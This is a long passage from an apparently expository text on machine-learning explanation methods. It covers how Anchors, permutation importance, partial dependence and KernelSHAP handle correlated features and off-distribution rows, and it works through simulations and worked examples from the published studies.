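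Rules helped people predict a model's answers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of 26 students, who could also say "I don't know". On the adult income data, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68% after one LIME explanation. But they answered only 43% of cases with the anchor, versus 89% with LIME. On the recidivism data, they were right in about 98% of the cases they answered with either explanation.

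### Reading a stated precision

To interpret a precision of 0.97, a user needs to know which rows the explainer drew and how it filled in the columns outside the rule. Coverage also depends on which rows are counted. Alibi calculates it on the training data, but *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, defines it on perturbed rows near the case being explained. A rule that covers 30% of those perturbed rows may cover a much smaller share of the training data.

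When no rule reaches the precision threshold, Alibi still returns the best one it found, so the user should compare the reported precision with the required one. Alibi's default search is also looser than the one in the 2018 paper. It keeps one candidate rule at each step instead of ten and uses 90% confidence instead of 95%.

A user can check whether a rule holds for real people by querying the model on held-out rows that satisfy it, without knowing the true outcomes. As with Trepan's leaves, 59 matching rows without an exception are enough to show a precision of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. Finding these rows is easy when the rule has wide coverage. But the anchors for Ribeiro and colleagues' neural network on the recidivism data covered only 1.1% of test rows on average, and finding 59 matches for a rule with that coverage would take about 5,400 held-out people.

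## A simulation in which the right answer is known

Hooker and Mentch, who used the example of pregnant men to argue against shuffling columns, also tested their argument on artificial data. They wrote the formula for the outcome themselves, so they knew how much each feature should count and could tell when an explanation was wrong. They studied two methods that describe a model over a whole data set.

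Permutation importance measures how much the model's error grows when a program shuffles one column. With squared error, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(y_i-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)^2-\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for row $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is that row with its value in column $j$ replaced by one from a random row.

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The program writes the same value, such as an age of 30, into every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows the same predictions as one line per row instead of averaging them.

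Both methods change a column's value in a real row without checking whether the new value fits the rest of the row. They therefore break that column's relationships with the other columns, as Alibi does when it writes a rule's values onto random rows.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

In the first design, each data set had 2,000 rows and ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was

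$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first two features had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the rest were independent. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

The first five features have equal coefficients, so they should have about the same rank. They did when there was no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 1.2. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

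### The linear exception

Hooker and Mentch prove a theorem that explains why linear regression is unaffected. Suppose the fitted slope for column $j$ is $\hat\beta_j$ and the model's error on row $i$ is $e_i$. If shuffling replaces $x_{ij}$ with $x'_{ij}$, the error becomes $e_i+\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})$. Squaring this gives

$$e_i^2+2e_i\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})+\hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})^2.$$

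The first term is the original squared error, which the definition subtracts. The middle term averages to zero over all shuffles, because least-squares errors add up to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data. The average squared difference between two random values from a column is twice its variance, so the expected importance is

$$E[I_j]=2\hat\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j).$$

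No other column appears in this formula, so correlation between features does not affect the importance. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 0.167 and a coefficient of 1.2 gives 0.240. The shuffled rows are as unrealistic as they are for a forest, but a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive a more general version. If the model is the true regression function and is additive (a sum of one-feature functions $f_j(x_j)$), the importance of feature $j$ is $2\operatorname{Var}(f_j(x_j))$. Shuffling would therefore give the right answer if it used the true formula, so the inflation in the ten-feature test comes from the fitted models.

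Their work also explains why some earlier studies found that correlation lowers permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch hold the coefficients fixed. Suppose instead that all variables have variance 1 and that two features each have a fixed correlation $\tau$ with the outcome. If the correlation between the features is $c$, each coefficient is $\tau/(1+c)$, which shrinks as $c$ grows. At $c=0.9$, the importance is 28% of its value at $c=0$.

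With the exception, importance follows correctly from the slope, but the slope itself can be wrong. Correlated columns make slopes harder to estimate, and *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature correlated with a useful one can keep a non-zero importance however large the test set is, because the error from a training set of fixed size remains.

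Adding products of features also removes the protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise products to the Boston house prices. It explained about 92% of the variation in test prices, but shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots gave an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices is 84. The model had learned the coefficients of its products from realistic combinations, and after the shuffle it was multiplying values that don't occur together.

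### How a forest fills an empty corner

In the second design, the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise. A second feature, $x_2$, has no effect but is strongly correlated with $x_1$. The real rows lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling either column puts rows in the two empty corners.

Suppose a simplified forest is trained on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the outcome equals $x_1$. Each tree splits three times on the way to a leaf, and each split halves the remaining range. The two columns are identical, so a tree can use either one. For a real row at (0.9, 0.9), every tree reaches the leaf containing the training rows between 0.875 and 1 and predicts about 0.94.

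Now the program shuffles $x_2$ and the row becomes (0.9, 0.1). One tree might treat it as follows.

1. It splits on $x_1$ at 0.5. The row has an $x_1$ of 0.9, so it joins the training rows between 0.5 and 1.
2. It splits on $x_2$ at 0.75. The row has an $x_2$ of 0.1, so it joins the rows between 0.5 and 0.75.
3. It splits on $x_1$ at 0.625, and the row joins those between 0.625 and 0.75.

The tree predicts 0.69, the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf, although the true formula gives 0.9. Those rows have $x_2$ values about 0.6 higher than the shuffled row's.

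Each of the three splits can use either column, which gives eight possible sequences. Each sequence sends this row to a different leaf, so the trees' predictions can come from anywhere on the diagonal. If all eight sequences are equally common, the forest predicts 0.5, so changing $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the prediction by 0.44, although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

In Hooker and Mentch's data the columns are not identical, and $x_1$ is the better predictor, so trees should choose it more often. If three in four splits used $x_1$, the simplified forest would predict 0.72, still well below 0.9. Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern in the average of 100 forests, whose predictions followed $x_1$ where there were data but also depended on $x_2$ in the corners. The ICE lines for individual rows were reasonably accurate within the range of the data but could be far off outside it.

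This borrowing doesn't fully explain the ten-feature result, where both correlated features matter equally. If the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, the simplified forest correctly predicts 1.0 at (0.9, 0.1). Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. Near the ends of a feature's range, forests tend to predict values too close to the middle, and the extra splits reduce this tendency.

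Neural networks go wrong in a different way, more through the variation among 100 networks than through their average. This variation grows quickly away from the data. Permutation importance squares the errors, so predictions that are too high or too low increase the importance.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, measured this variation. They trained 100 networks, each on a new sample of 200 rows, with two almost identical features and the outcome $x_1+x_2^2$ plus noise. On the square-root scale they use, Gregorutti and colleagues' formula gives importances of 0.41 and 0.43. The importances computed from the networks averaged 0.47 and 0.51, but for one network they were 0.20 and 0.93. All the networks predicted about as well in cross-validation as the noise allowed, so an accuracy check wouldn't have identified the ones whose importances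 were far off.

### When the problem shrinks

When the features are weakly correlated, the corners contain real rows. Shuffling puts 4% of rows, or 80 out of 2,000, in the corner where $x_1$ is above 0.8 and $x_2$ is below 0.2. If the two features come from correlated normal variables, as in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, a correlation of 0.25 would put about 44 real rows there. At 0.9, fewer than one data set in 100 would have any real rows there.

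In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) tested correlations of 0.25 and 0.75 in random forests. They measured extrapolation as the average distance between a row and the training rows that share its leaves, then compared each feature's result with that of a column of random noise. For a block of three features with a correlation of 0.25, the importances were only slightly inflated and the ranking was still right, but at 0.75 the ranking was wrong. The test becomes unreliable in tables with many columns because all the distances become similar.

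More training data helps where real rows are rare but possible. It helps little in the far corners, since the corner described above would probably stay empty even with 100,000 rows at a correlation of 0.9. It doesn't help at all when one column is computed from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a density column that is computed from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling any of these four columns produces rows that break the formula, however many images the telescope records.

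The type of model matters too. Zhu and Apley find that shuffling gives reliable rankings when a model extrapolates well. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test and confirmed the inflation for forests at a correlation of 0.9, but not for neural networks, whose importances stayed close to their values without correlation. Their networks were more accurate than their forests, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 compared with 0.85. The finding for forests is better established than the one for networks, on which Borgonovo and colleagues disagree with Hooker and Mentch. A different way of training could account for the disagreement, because the data don't determine what a network predicts in an empty corner.

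### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and Mentch recommend methods that require at least one more model. The most direct is to remove a feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. A variant keeps the number of columns the same by shuffling the feature's column before retraining. Both require a training run for every feature and access to the training data and method, which a customer of a secret scoring formula doesn't have. The results also describe the retrained models, which may use the remaining features differently from the original.

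Conditional permutation draws each new value conditionally on the rest of the row. It avoids retraining the model, but the conditional distribution must be known or estimated. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this distribution exactly in their simulation, which is rarely possible with real data.

These methods gave similar rankings in the simulation, and all of them lowered the importance of the correlated pair. The table shows the effect of conditional permutation on the true formula when the correlation is 0.9.

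| Features | Coefficient | Importance with ordinary shuffling | Importance with conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.034 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With conditional permutation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. Once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ can vary only a little, so redrawing it hardly changes the prediction. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and accept it. Zhu and Apley consider it "just as concerning" as extrapolation, because the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fall to zero as their correlation approaches 1, however large their coefficients are.

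The two sides measure different things. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines conditional importance as the predictive value a feature adds once all the others are known. By that definition the low scores are correct, and they are misleading only as a guide to the coefficients. Hooker and Mentch suggest also removing or shuffling correlated features together. Under the true formula, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives an importance of 0.63, higher than that of any single feature.

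They saw a similar disagreement in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in a trained forest and low when they shuffled it and retrained. They warn that the first ranking could lead an analyst to select temperature over the year, which might make the model worse. But the data also include a "feels like" temperature, which a retrained forest can use instead, so the low rank isn't evidence that the original forest ignored temperature.

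Hooker and Mentch's third remedy is distillation. The analyst fits an additive model to the black box's predictions, or directly to the data, and plots the additive model's curve for each feature. Because the fit uses only real rows, the black box never has to extrapolate. But one-feature curves can't show interactions, and if two columns are almost identical, real rows provide little information about which one the black box uses.

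Later work supports the diagnosis but is less positive about the remedies. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) confirms the inflated rankings, but reports that a conditional measure based on knockoffs can also mislead when correlation is moderate or strong. Knockoffs are synthetic columns that imitate the correlations of the real ones. *MDA for random forests* (2021) offers a corrected measure that estimates how much explained variance a forest loses without a feature. This measure gives low scores to both features in a strongly correlated pair, which suits someone choosing a small set of predictors.

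Borgonovo and colleagues propose a form of conditional permutation that converts each column to a normal scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles the prediction errors and converts the result back. In the ten-feature test, it came close to the correct conditional values for linear models and networks but was less consistent for forests. The test favours this method because the simulated features have exactly the normal-scale dependence that it assumes. On the Boston data, the method reduced the importance of the zoning column from 220 to 0.72, while their knockoff version reduced it only to 54. Both methods are meant to produce realistic rows, so at least one of them must have failed for this column.

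Zhu and Apley prefer accumulated local effects, which avoid large jumps in a feature's value and conditional sampling. Their program divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, moves each real row's value to the two ends of its interval, and records the difference between the two predictions. It then adds up these differences along the range and uses the variance of the running total as the feature's importance. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are. Across the 100 networks, the most unequal pair of scores was 0.20 and 0.38, much closer than the 0.20 and 0.93 from shuffling.

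### From data sets to single predictions

LIME's default sampler for tables puts as many rows in the empty corners as shuffling does, so the surrogate learns from the forest's extrapolated predictions. Hooker and Mentch write that LIME doesn't suffer from extrapolation because it examines the model close to real data, but this is true of a version that makes only small changes to numeric columns. The simplified forest with equally common sequences treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, so for a row at (0.9, 0.9) LIME would give them equal coefficients, even though only $x_1$ affects the outcome. Whether this is an error depends on whether the explanation should describe the forest everywhere or only where real data occur.

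The linear exception carries over as well. It follows from the closed form for LIME's coefficients, and it extends to any additive black box.

The upward bias in permutation importance doesn't carry over to LIME. Permutation importance compares predictions with true outcomes and squares the errors, so random errors in empty regions tend to increase it. LIME fits the predictions themselves, so the same errors can raise a coefficient, lower it or change its sign. The simulations also average over whole data sets, so they don't show how often a single explanation would be seriously wrong.

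The error can be very large for a single prediction. In Borgonovo and colleagues' Boston study, the regression with products predicted a price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, for a house worth 8.8. When they explained this prediction with SHAP values, the quantities that KernelSHAP estimates, the property-tax rate received a value of 448, about 75 times the predicted price. One of the altered rows used to compute that value had a predicted price of −1,000.

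## KernelSHAP: splicing real rows together

The SHAP values in the Boston study come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and the rule credits each with how much the team's earnings rise when they join. This amount depends on the order of joining, so each member's share is the average over all possible orders.

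To explain a prediction, the program treats the features as the members. The earnings of a set of features $S$, written $v(S)$, are the model's average prediction when only those features have the values of the explained row. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum covers every set of features $S$ that excludes $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

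Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the example of a moving company whose model gives a score of 1 to men who lift well and 0 to everyone else. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The applicant whose score is being explained is a man who lifts well.

| Features with the applicant's own values | Average score |
|---|---|
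| None | 0.5 |
| Sex | 0.5 |
| Lifting | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Sex adds nothing if it comes before lifting and 0.1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.05. Lifting adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the average score of 0.5.

### Filling in absent features

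*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which fills in absent features with values from real rows, called the background data.

1. The program chooses a set of features to keep.
2. It copies the explained row's values for those features.
3. It takes all the other values from one background row.
4. It queries the model on the combined row.
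5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with every background row and averages the predictions.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write this average as

$$v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $x_S$ contains the explained row's values for the features in $S$, and $b^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ contains the $k$-th background row's values for the rest.

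In the moving company example, keeping only the lifting value means taking sex from a random applicant. This produces a man who lifts well, with a score of 1, in 90% of cases and a woman who lifts well, with a score of 0, in the other 10%, which gives the average of 0.9 in the table. But no woman in the data lifts well, so the whole value of 0.05 for sex comes from off-distribution rows. Those rows are useful here because they show that the model would reject a woman who lifts well, which no real applicant could have shown.

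### The weighted regression

A table with 20 features has over a million possible sets, too many to query one by one. Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem, which a program can solve approximately from a sample of sets:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d}\;\sum_{S}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2$$

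The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces $\phi_0$ to equal the average prediction and the sum of all the $\phi$ values to equal the explained prediction. In the moving company example, the two remaining sets have equal weights. The program therefore minimizes $\phi_{\text{sex}}^2+(0.4-\phi_{\text{lifting}})^2$ with the two values adding up to 0.5, which again gives 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting.

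KernelSHAP therefore fits a linear surrogate to 1s and 0s, as LIME does, but its weights depend only on how many features the program keeps, not on how far the replaced values are from the originals. With 12 features, 24 of the 4,094 sets keep or replace just one feature, and together they have 36% of the finite weight. A row with one original value has the same weight as a row with eleven. Aas and colleagues describe the result as a comparison with the global average, whereas LIME is meant to compare a person with similar people.

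The method needs many queries. By default, the SHAP library samples $2d+2{,}048$ sets, and each set needs one query per background row. Amazon Web Services' *Synthetic dataset* gives a total of 2,088 queries for a table with 20 features and one background row. With 100 background rows, the total would be 208,800, compared with 5,000 for LIME. Tables with few features need fewer queries, since ten features have only 1,022 sets apart from the empty and full ones. Since version 0.47.0, the library also keeps only ten features by default, so a value of zero in a table with more features may result from this setting.

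### What a splice keeps together

Suppose a program explains a prediction for a married manager in a table like UCI Adult and keeps age, sex and relationship.

| | Age | Sex | Relationship | Marital status | Occupation | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained row | 45 | Male | Husband | Married | Manager | 50 |
| Background row | 19 | Female | Child | Never married | Sales | 20 |
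| Spliced row | 45 | Male | Husband | Never married | Sales | 20 |

The three kept values fit together because they describe one real person, and the three replacement values fit together because they come from another. A husband is male, and a part-time job in sales is common. The unrealistic combination, a husband who has never married, has one value from each row. Alibi's sampler for Anchors also joins two blocks of columns this way, but KernelSHAP divides the columns in hundreds or thousands of different ways.

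Drawing each replaced column separately breaks more links between columns than splicing does. A table with 12 columns has 66 pairs of columns. If the program keeps one column, splicing breaks the links in 11 pairs, while separate draws break all 66. If it keeps six columns, splicing breaks 36 and separate draws break 51.

The difference can be large when columns come in closely linked pairs. In the earlier example of five pairs whose values lie within 0.1 of each other, separate draws produced a realistic row about once in 4,000 attempts. A splice that keeps a single column splits only one pair, so about 19% of the rows are realistic. But a splice that keeps one column from every pair splits all five, so it produces realistic rows no more often than separate draws.

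Merrick and Taly calculated the moving company's Shapley values with three sources of replacements.

| Source of the replaced values | Value for sex | Value for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| One real row (KernelSHAP) | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each column drawn separately at its own frequencies | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Each column drawn uniformly | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model requires both features equally, yet only uniform draws give them equal Shapley values. Merrick and Taly attribute this to the other two samplers giving too little credit to features with common values. Nine in ten applicants are men, so replacing the applicant's sex seldom changes anything.

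Uniform draws did badly on real data, however. Merrick and Taly trained a model with five features on UCI Adult and explained its low prediction for a well-educated person. Uniform draws gave capital gains a value of −0.79, although this person had none, like over 90% of people in the data. Almost every uniform draw produces a gain above zero, so the explanation compared this person mostly with a kind of person who is rare in the data. Splicing and separate draws both gave −0.03. The values for the other features also differed by at most 0.02 between those two samplers, so taking the replaced values from the same row mattered little in this small model.

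With any of these samplers, a feature the model never uses gets a value of exactly zero. If the moving company hired every man and nobody else, KernelSHAP would give lifting zero, even though lifting and sex are related in the data. This is a strong argument for breaking the link between the two blocks.

Lundberg and Lee, however, introduced splicing as an approximation. They define a SHAP value using replacements that fit the kept values, and splicing gives the same result when the features are independent. Aas and colleagues point out that features are rarely independent, and warn that the approximation can be badly wrong when they are strongly related.

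### The background is part of the question

A linear model shows most simply how the background affects the answer. If the model has slope $\beta_j$ for feature $j$, KernelSHAP gives that feature the value

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\bigl(x_j-\bar b_j\bigr),$$

where $\bar b_j$ is the feature's mean in the background data. Suppose each year of age adds 0.01 to a predicted risk, and the applicant is 45. Age gets a value of 0.07 if the background's mean age is 38, zero if it is 45, and −0.25 if the background consists of pensioners with a mean age of 70. The model and the applicant are the same each time. Links between columns don't appear in the formula, so the linear exception for shuffling also applies to splicing.

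Merrick and Taly prove that, for any model, the Shapley values for a whole background are the average of the values for each background row alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses this result to interpret the values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where $r$ is a background row. The more familiar comparison with the average prediction can be odd, because there may be no row with that prediction. At the moving company, the average score is 0.5, but every applicant scores 0 or 1.

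A rejected loan applicant might want a comparison with successful applicants. Merrick and Taly took one application rejected by a model that predicts default and explained the rejection twice, first by comparing it with all applications and then with only the accepted ones.

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Value for recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
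| Value for credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Value for income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Value for debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The applicant's predicted risk was 0.28 in both cases. With all applications as the background, three of the features appear to have played no part in the rejection.

Averaging over the background can also hide effects that cancel. For one prediction of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a value of only 3 rentals. But when Merrick and Taly compared the case with one background row at a time, the hour had the largest value, positive or negative, in over 60% of the comparisons. They recommend looking at the spread as well as the average.

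Using a single background row avoids this averaging and needs only one query per set. But according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the result depends heavily on which row is chosen, and tables rarely have a neutral one. Zeros, means and medians can each give a different explanation.

The exact choice of background rows should matter less when there are many of them from the same population. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the difference between using the training data and the full data as the background is negligible, as long as the two have the same distribution. This is reasonable for large backgrounds, but users often choose small ones to save time. Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval for the attribution to hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals with 100 random background rows, and from 0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

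Small backgrounds can change which feature ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same models, drawing 100 new background rows each time. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. The data set has ten features, so the program's limit of 1,024 feature sets covered every possible combination, and most of this variation probably came from the background. On two smaller data sets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

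### Averaged rows and categorical codes

The SHAP library's documentation suggests summarizing a large background with k-means to save queries. K-means sorts the rows into $k$ clusters and replaces each cluster with its average, or centre. The program then splices the explained row with a few dozen centres instead of thousands of rows, and weights each centre by the size of its cluster.

Averaging doesn't work for categorical codes. If 3 means "clerk" and 8 means "welder", a cluster with equal numbers of each has an average code of 5.5. In the census study, Patel's encoder would have turned such a code into a row of zeros, which describes a person with no occupation. Patel therefore used 40 real rows as the background.

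The k-means helper in the *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module* rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data. This makes every code valid, but 5.5 becomes 5 or 6, which may be an occupation that nobody in the cluster has. The helper also rounds each column separately, so a centre can contain an unrealistic combination even before splicing.

If the program treats one-hot columns as separate features, it can produce people with two jobs or none, as LIME does, even when the background rows are real. When the explained person is a nurse and the background person is a welder, this happens in the half of all possible feature sets that keep one of the two job columns and replace the other.

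Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page describes how to avoid both problems in Alibi. The user can group the columns that encode one categorical feature, so that Alibi keeps or replaces them together. If the user specifies groups or categorical columns, Alibi also shortens a large background by picking real rows at random instead of using k-means. The user could instead calculate a value for each yes/no column and add them up to get one number per categorical feature, but the impossible rows would still affect that number.

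K-means can change the explanation in numeric tables too, because a nonlinear model's prediction for a cluster's average row usually differs from its average prediction for the rows in that cluster. Hwang and colleagues found that k-means made explanations much more stable between runs, but often moved them away from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background list by more than the study's threshold in 89% of explanations with k-means, compared with 6% with random rows.

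### An outlier detector with a known answer

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested splicing on artificial data in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. Each data set had 10,000 rows and 20 numeric features. For each row, they picked a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of that value. In the other 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, so a typical outlier had five values near 1 and fifteen near 0.

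Frye and colleagues made eight data sets with different amounts of noise and trained an isolation forest on each. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that end up alone after only a few splits. The forests identified every outlier in all eight. The correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features, and Frye and colleagues counted any other result as an error.

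With spliced rows, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. In one example, the seventh feature, which had a normal reading, received a larger value than three of the five responsible features. Replacements that fit the kept values gave far fewer errors at the same noise levels.

The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. Suppose the program explains the typical outlier and keeps only the seventh feature, which is near 0. Half of the background rows have all their values near 1. Splicing the kept value into one of these rows gives nineteen values near 1 and one near 0, which breaks the pattern of the data. The detector may flag this row even though the values of the five responsible features all come from the background row.

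To see the effect on the Shapley values, suppose a simplified detector returns 1 if a row contains both high and low readings and 0 otherwise, and ignore the few outliers in the background. With splicing, the first feature in any order raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, and the first feature that disagrees with those already kept adds the other 0.5. Averaged over all orders, each of the five responsible features gets 0.10 and each of the others gets 0.033. If the replacements always agreed with the kept values where possible, these values would be 0.15 and 0.017. Splicing therefore reduces the ratio of a responsible feature's value to that of each of the others from nine to three.

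This simplified detector would still rank the right five features highest. The real forest's scores for spliced rows also depend on where its random divisions fall, and Frye and colleagues found that these scores were distributed very differently from those for real rows. Such irregularities can change the ranking more easily when the five features have a smaller lead.

The experiment is an unusually hard test for splicing because an outlier detector is supposed to react to combinations that real data don't contain, and all 20 features measure nearly the same thing. The comparison method also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, since Frye and colleagues could draw its replacements from the formulas that generated the data. The error rates therefore don't indicate how often KernelSHAP would be wrong about a credit model with loosely related columns.

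A builder can make a model look better on synthetic rows than it is on real ones, so these explanations are weak evidence for anyone who doesn't trust the builder.

### A feature that seems to reduce accuracy

Shapley values can also describe a model over a whole data set. For each row, the program computes Shapley values for the probability that the model gives the row's true class. It then averages each feature's values across all rows. The averages should show how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy.

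Frye and colleagues calculated these averages for a neural network that uses eight physical measurements to predict whether an abalone, a type of sea snail, is older or younger than the median age. Its test accuracy was 78%. With spliced rows, one measurement received a large negative average, as if the network would be more accurate without it. The averages were positive when the replacements fitted the kept values. Four of the measurements are weights and three are lengths, so they are closely related, and a splice can easily combine a large animal's weight with a small one's length.

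To show how a useful feature can get a negative value, Frye and colleagues imagine a disease in which sicker patients receive more intensive treatment. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of them receive intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the mild cases. The model predicts each group's risk of death correctly.

| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
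| Mild illness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Severe illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The model gives the true outcome an average probability of 0.694, while guessing from the overall death rate would give 0.5. KernelSHAP's rule divides the difference of 0.194 into 0.217 for severity and −0.023 for treatment.

Treatment gets a negative value because splicing breaks the link between treatment and severity. When the program keeps "intensive treatment" and takes the severity from random patients, the average predicted risk is 0.45. But 73% of the real patients with intensive treatment die, because most of them are severely ill. For standard treatment, the spliced average is 0.55 and the real death rate is 27%. Keeping only the treatment therefore moves the prediction in the wrong direction for both groups. The treatment column is still slightly useful to the model. Without it, the best model would give the true outcome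 an average probability of 0.692 instead of 0.694.

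## Conditional sampling, and what an explanation is meant to describe

KernelSHAP breaks the links between features at one step, when it fills in the absent features without looking at the values it has kept. Aas and colleagues changed that step and left the rest of the method alone. Their version draws the replacements from their conditional distribution given the kept values, so the earnings of a set of features $S$ become

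$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ contains the explained row's values for the kept features and $X_{\bar S}$ the random values of the others.

Each set of kept features needs its own conditional distribution, which the program has to estimate from the training rows. With ten features, that means 1,022 distributions.

### Drawing replacements that fit

The simplest sampler treats the columns as jointly normal. It estimates the column means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ once. For any kept set, the replacements then follow a normal distribution with mean and covariance

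$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The subscripts mark the parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the kept features $S$ and the replaced features $\bar S$. Suppose two exam scores each have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.9, and the student whose prediction is being explained scored 70 on the first exam. If the program keeps that score, it draws the second from a normal distribution with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 4.4. KernelSHAP would instead draw it from the whole class's scores on the second exam.

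Sampling from normal distributions can produce negative incomes here, as it does in LIME. A second sampler, the Gaussian copula, avoids this by working with ranks.

1. It converts each value to its rank within the column, and each rank to the matching point on a standard normal curve.
2. It draws the replacements on that scale, using the formulas above.
3. It converts each draw back to the value with the same rank in the original column.

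The copula draws values within each column's real range. But it uses a correlation matrix to describe how the columns move together, so it misses patterns such as two columns that are strongly correlated only when both are very low.

A third sampler makes no assumption about shape. It looks for training rows that resemble the explained row on the kept features, and gives training row $i$ the weight

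$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad D_i^2=\frac{(x_S-x_S^{i})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x_S^{i})}{|S|}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ puts the columns on a common scale and accounts for their correlations. The program combines the explained row's kept values with the other values from each of the closest rows, then takes a weighted average of the predictions. If $\sigma$ is very large, every row has the same weight and the method reduces to KernelSHAP. A small $\sigma$ bases the average on fewer rows that match more closely.

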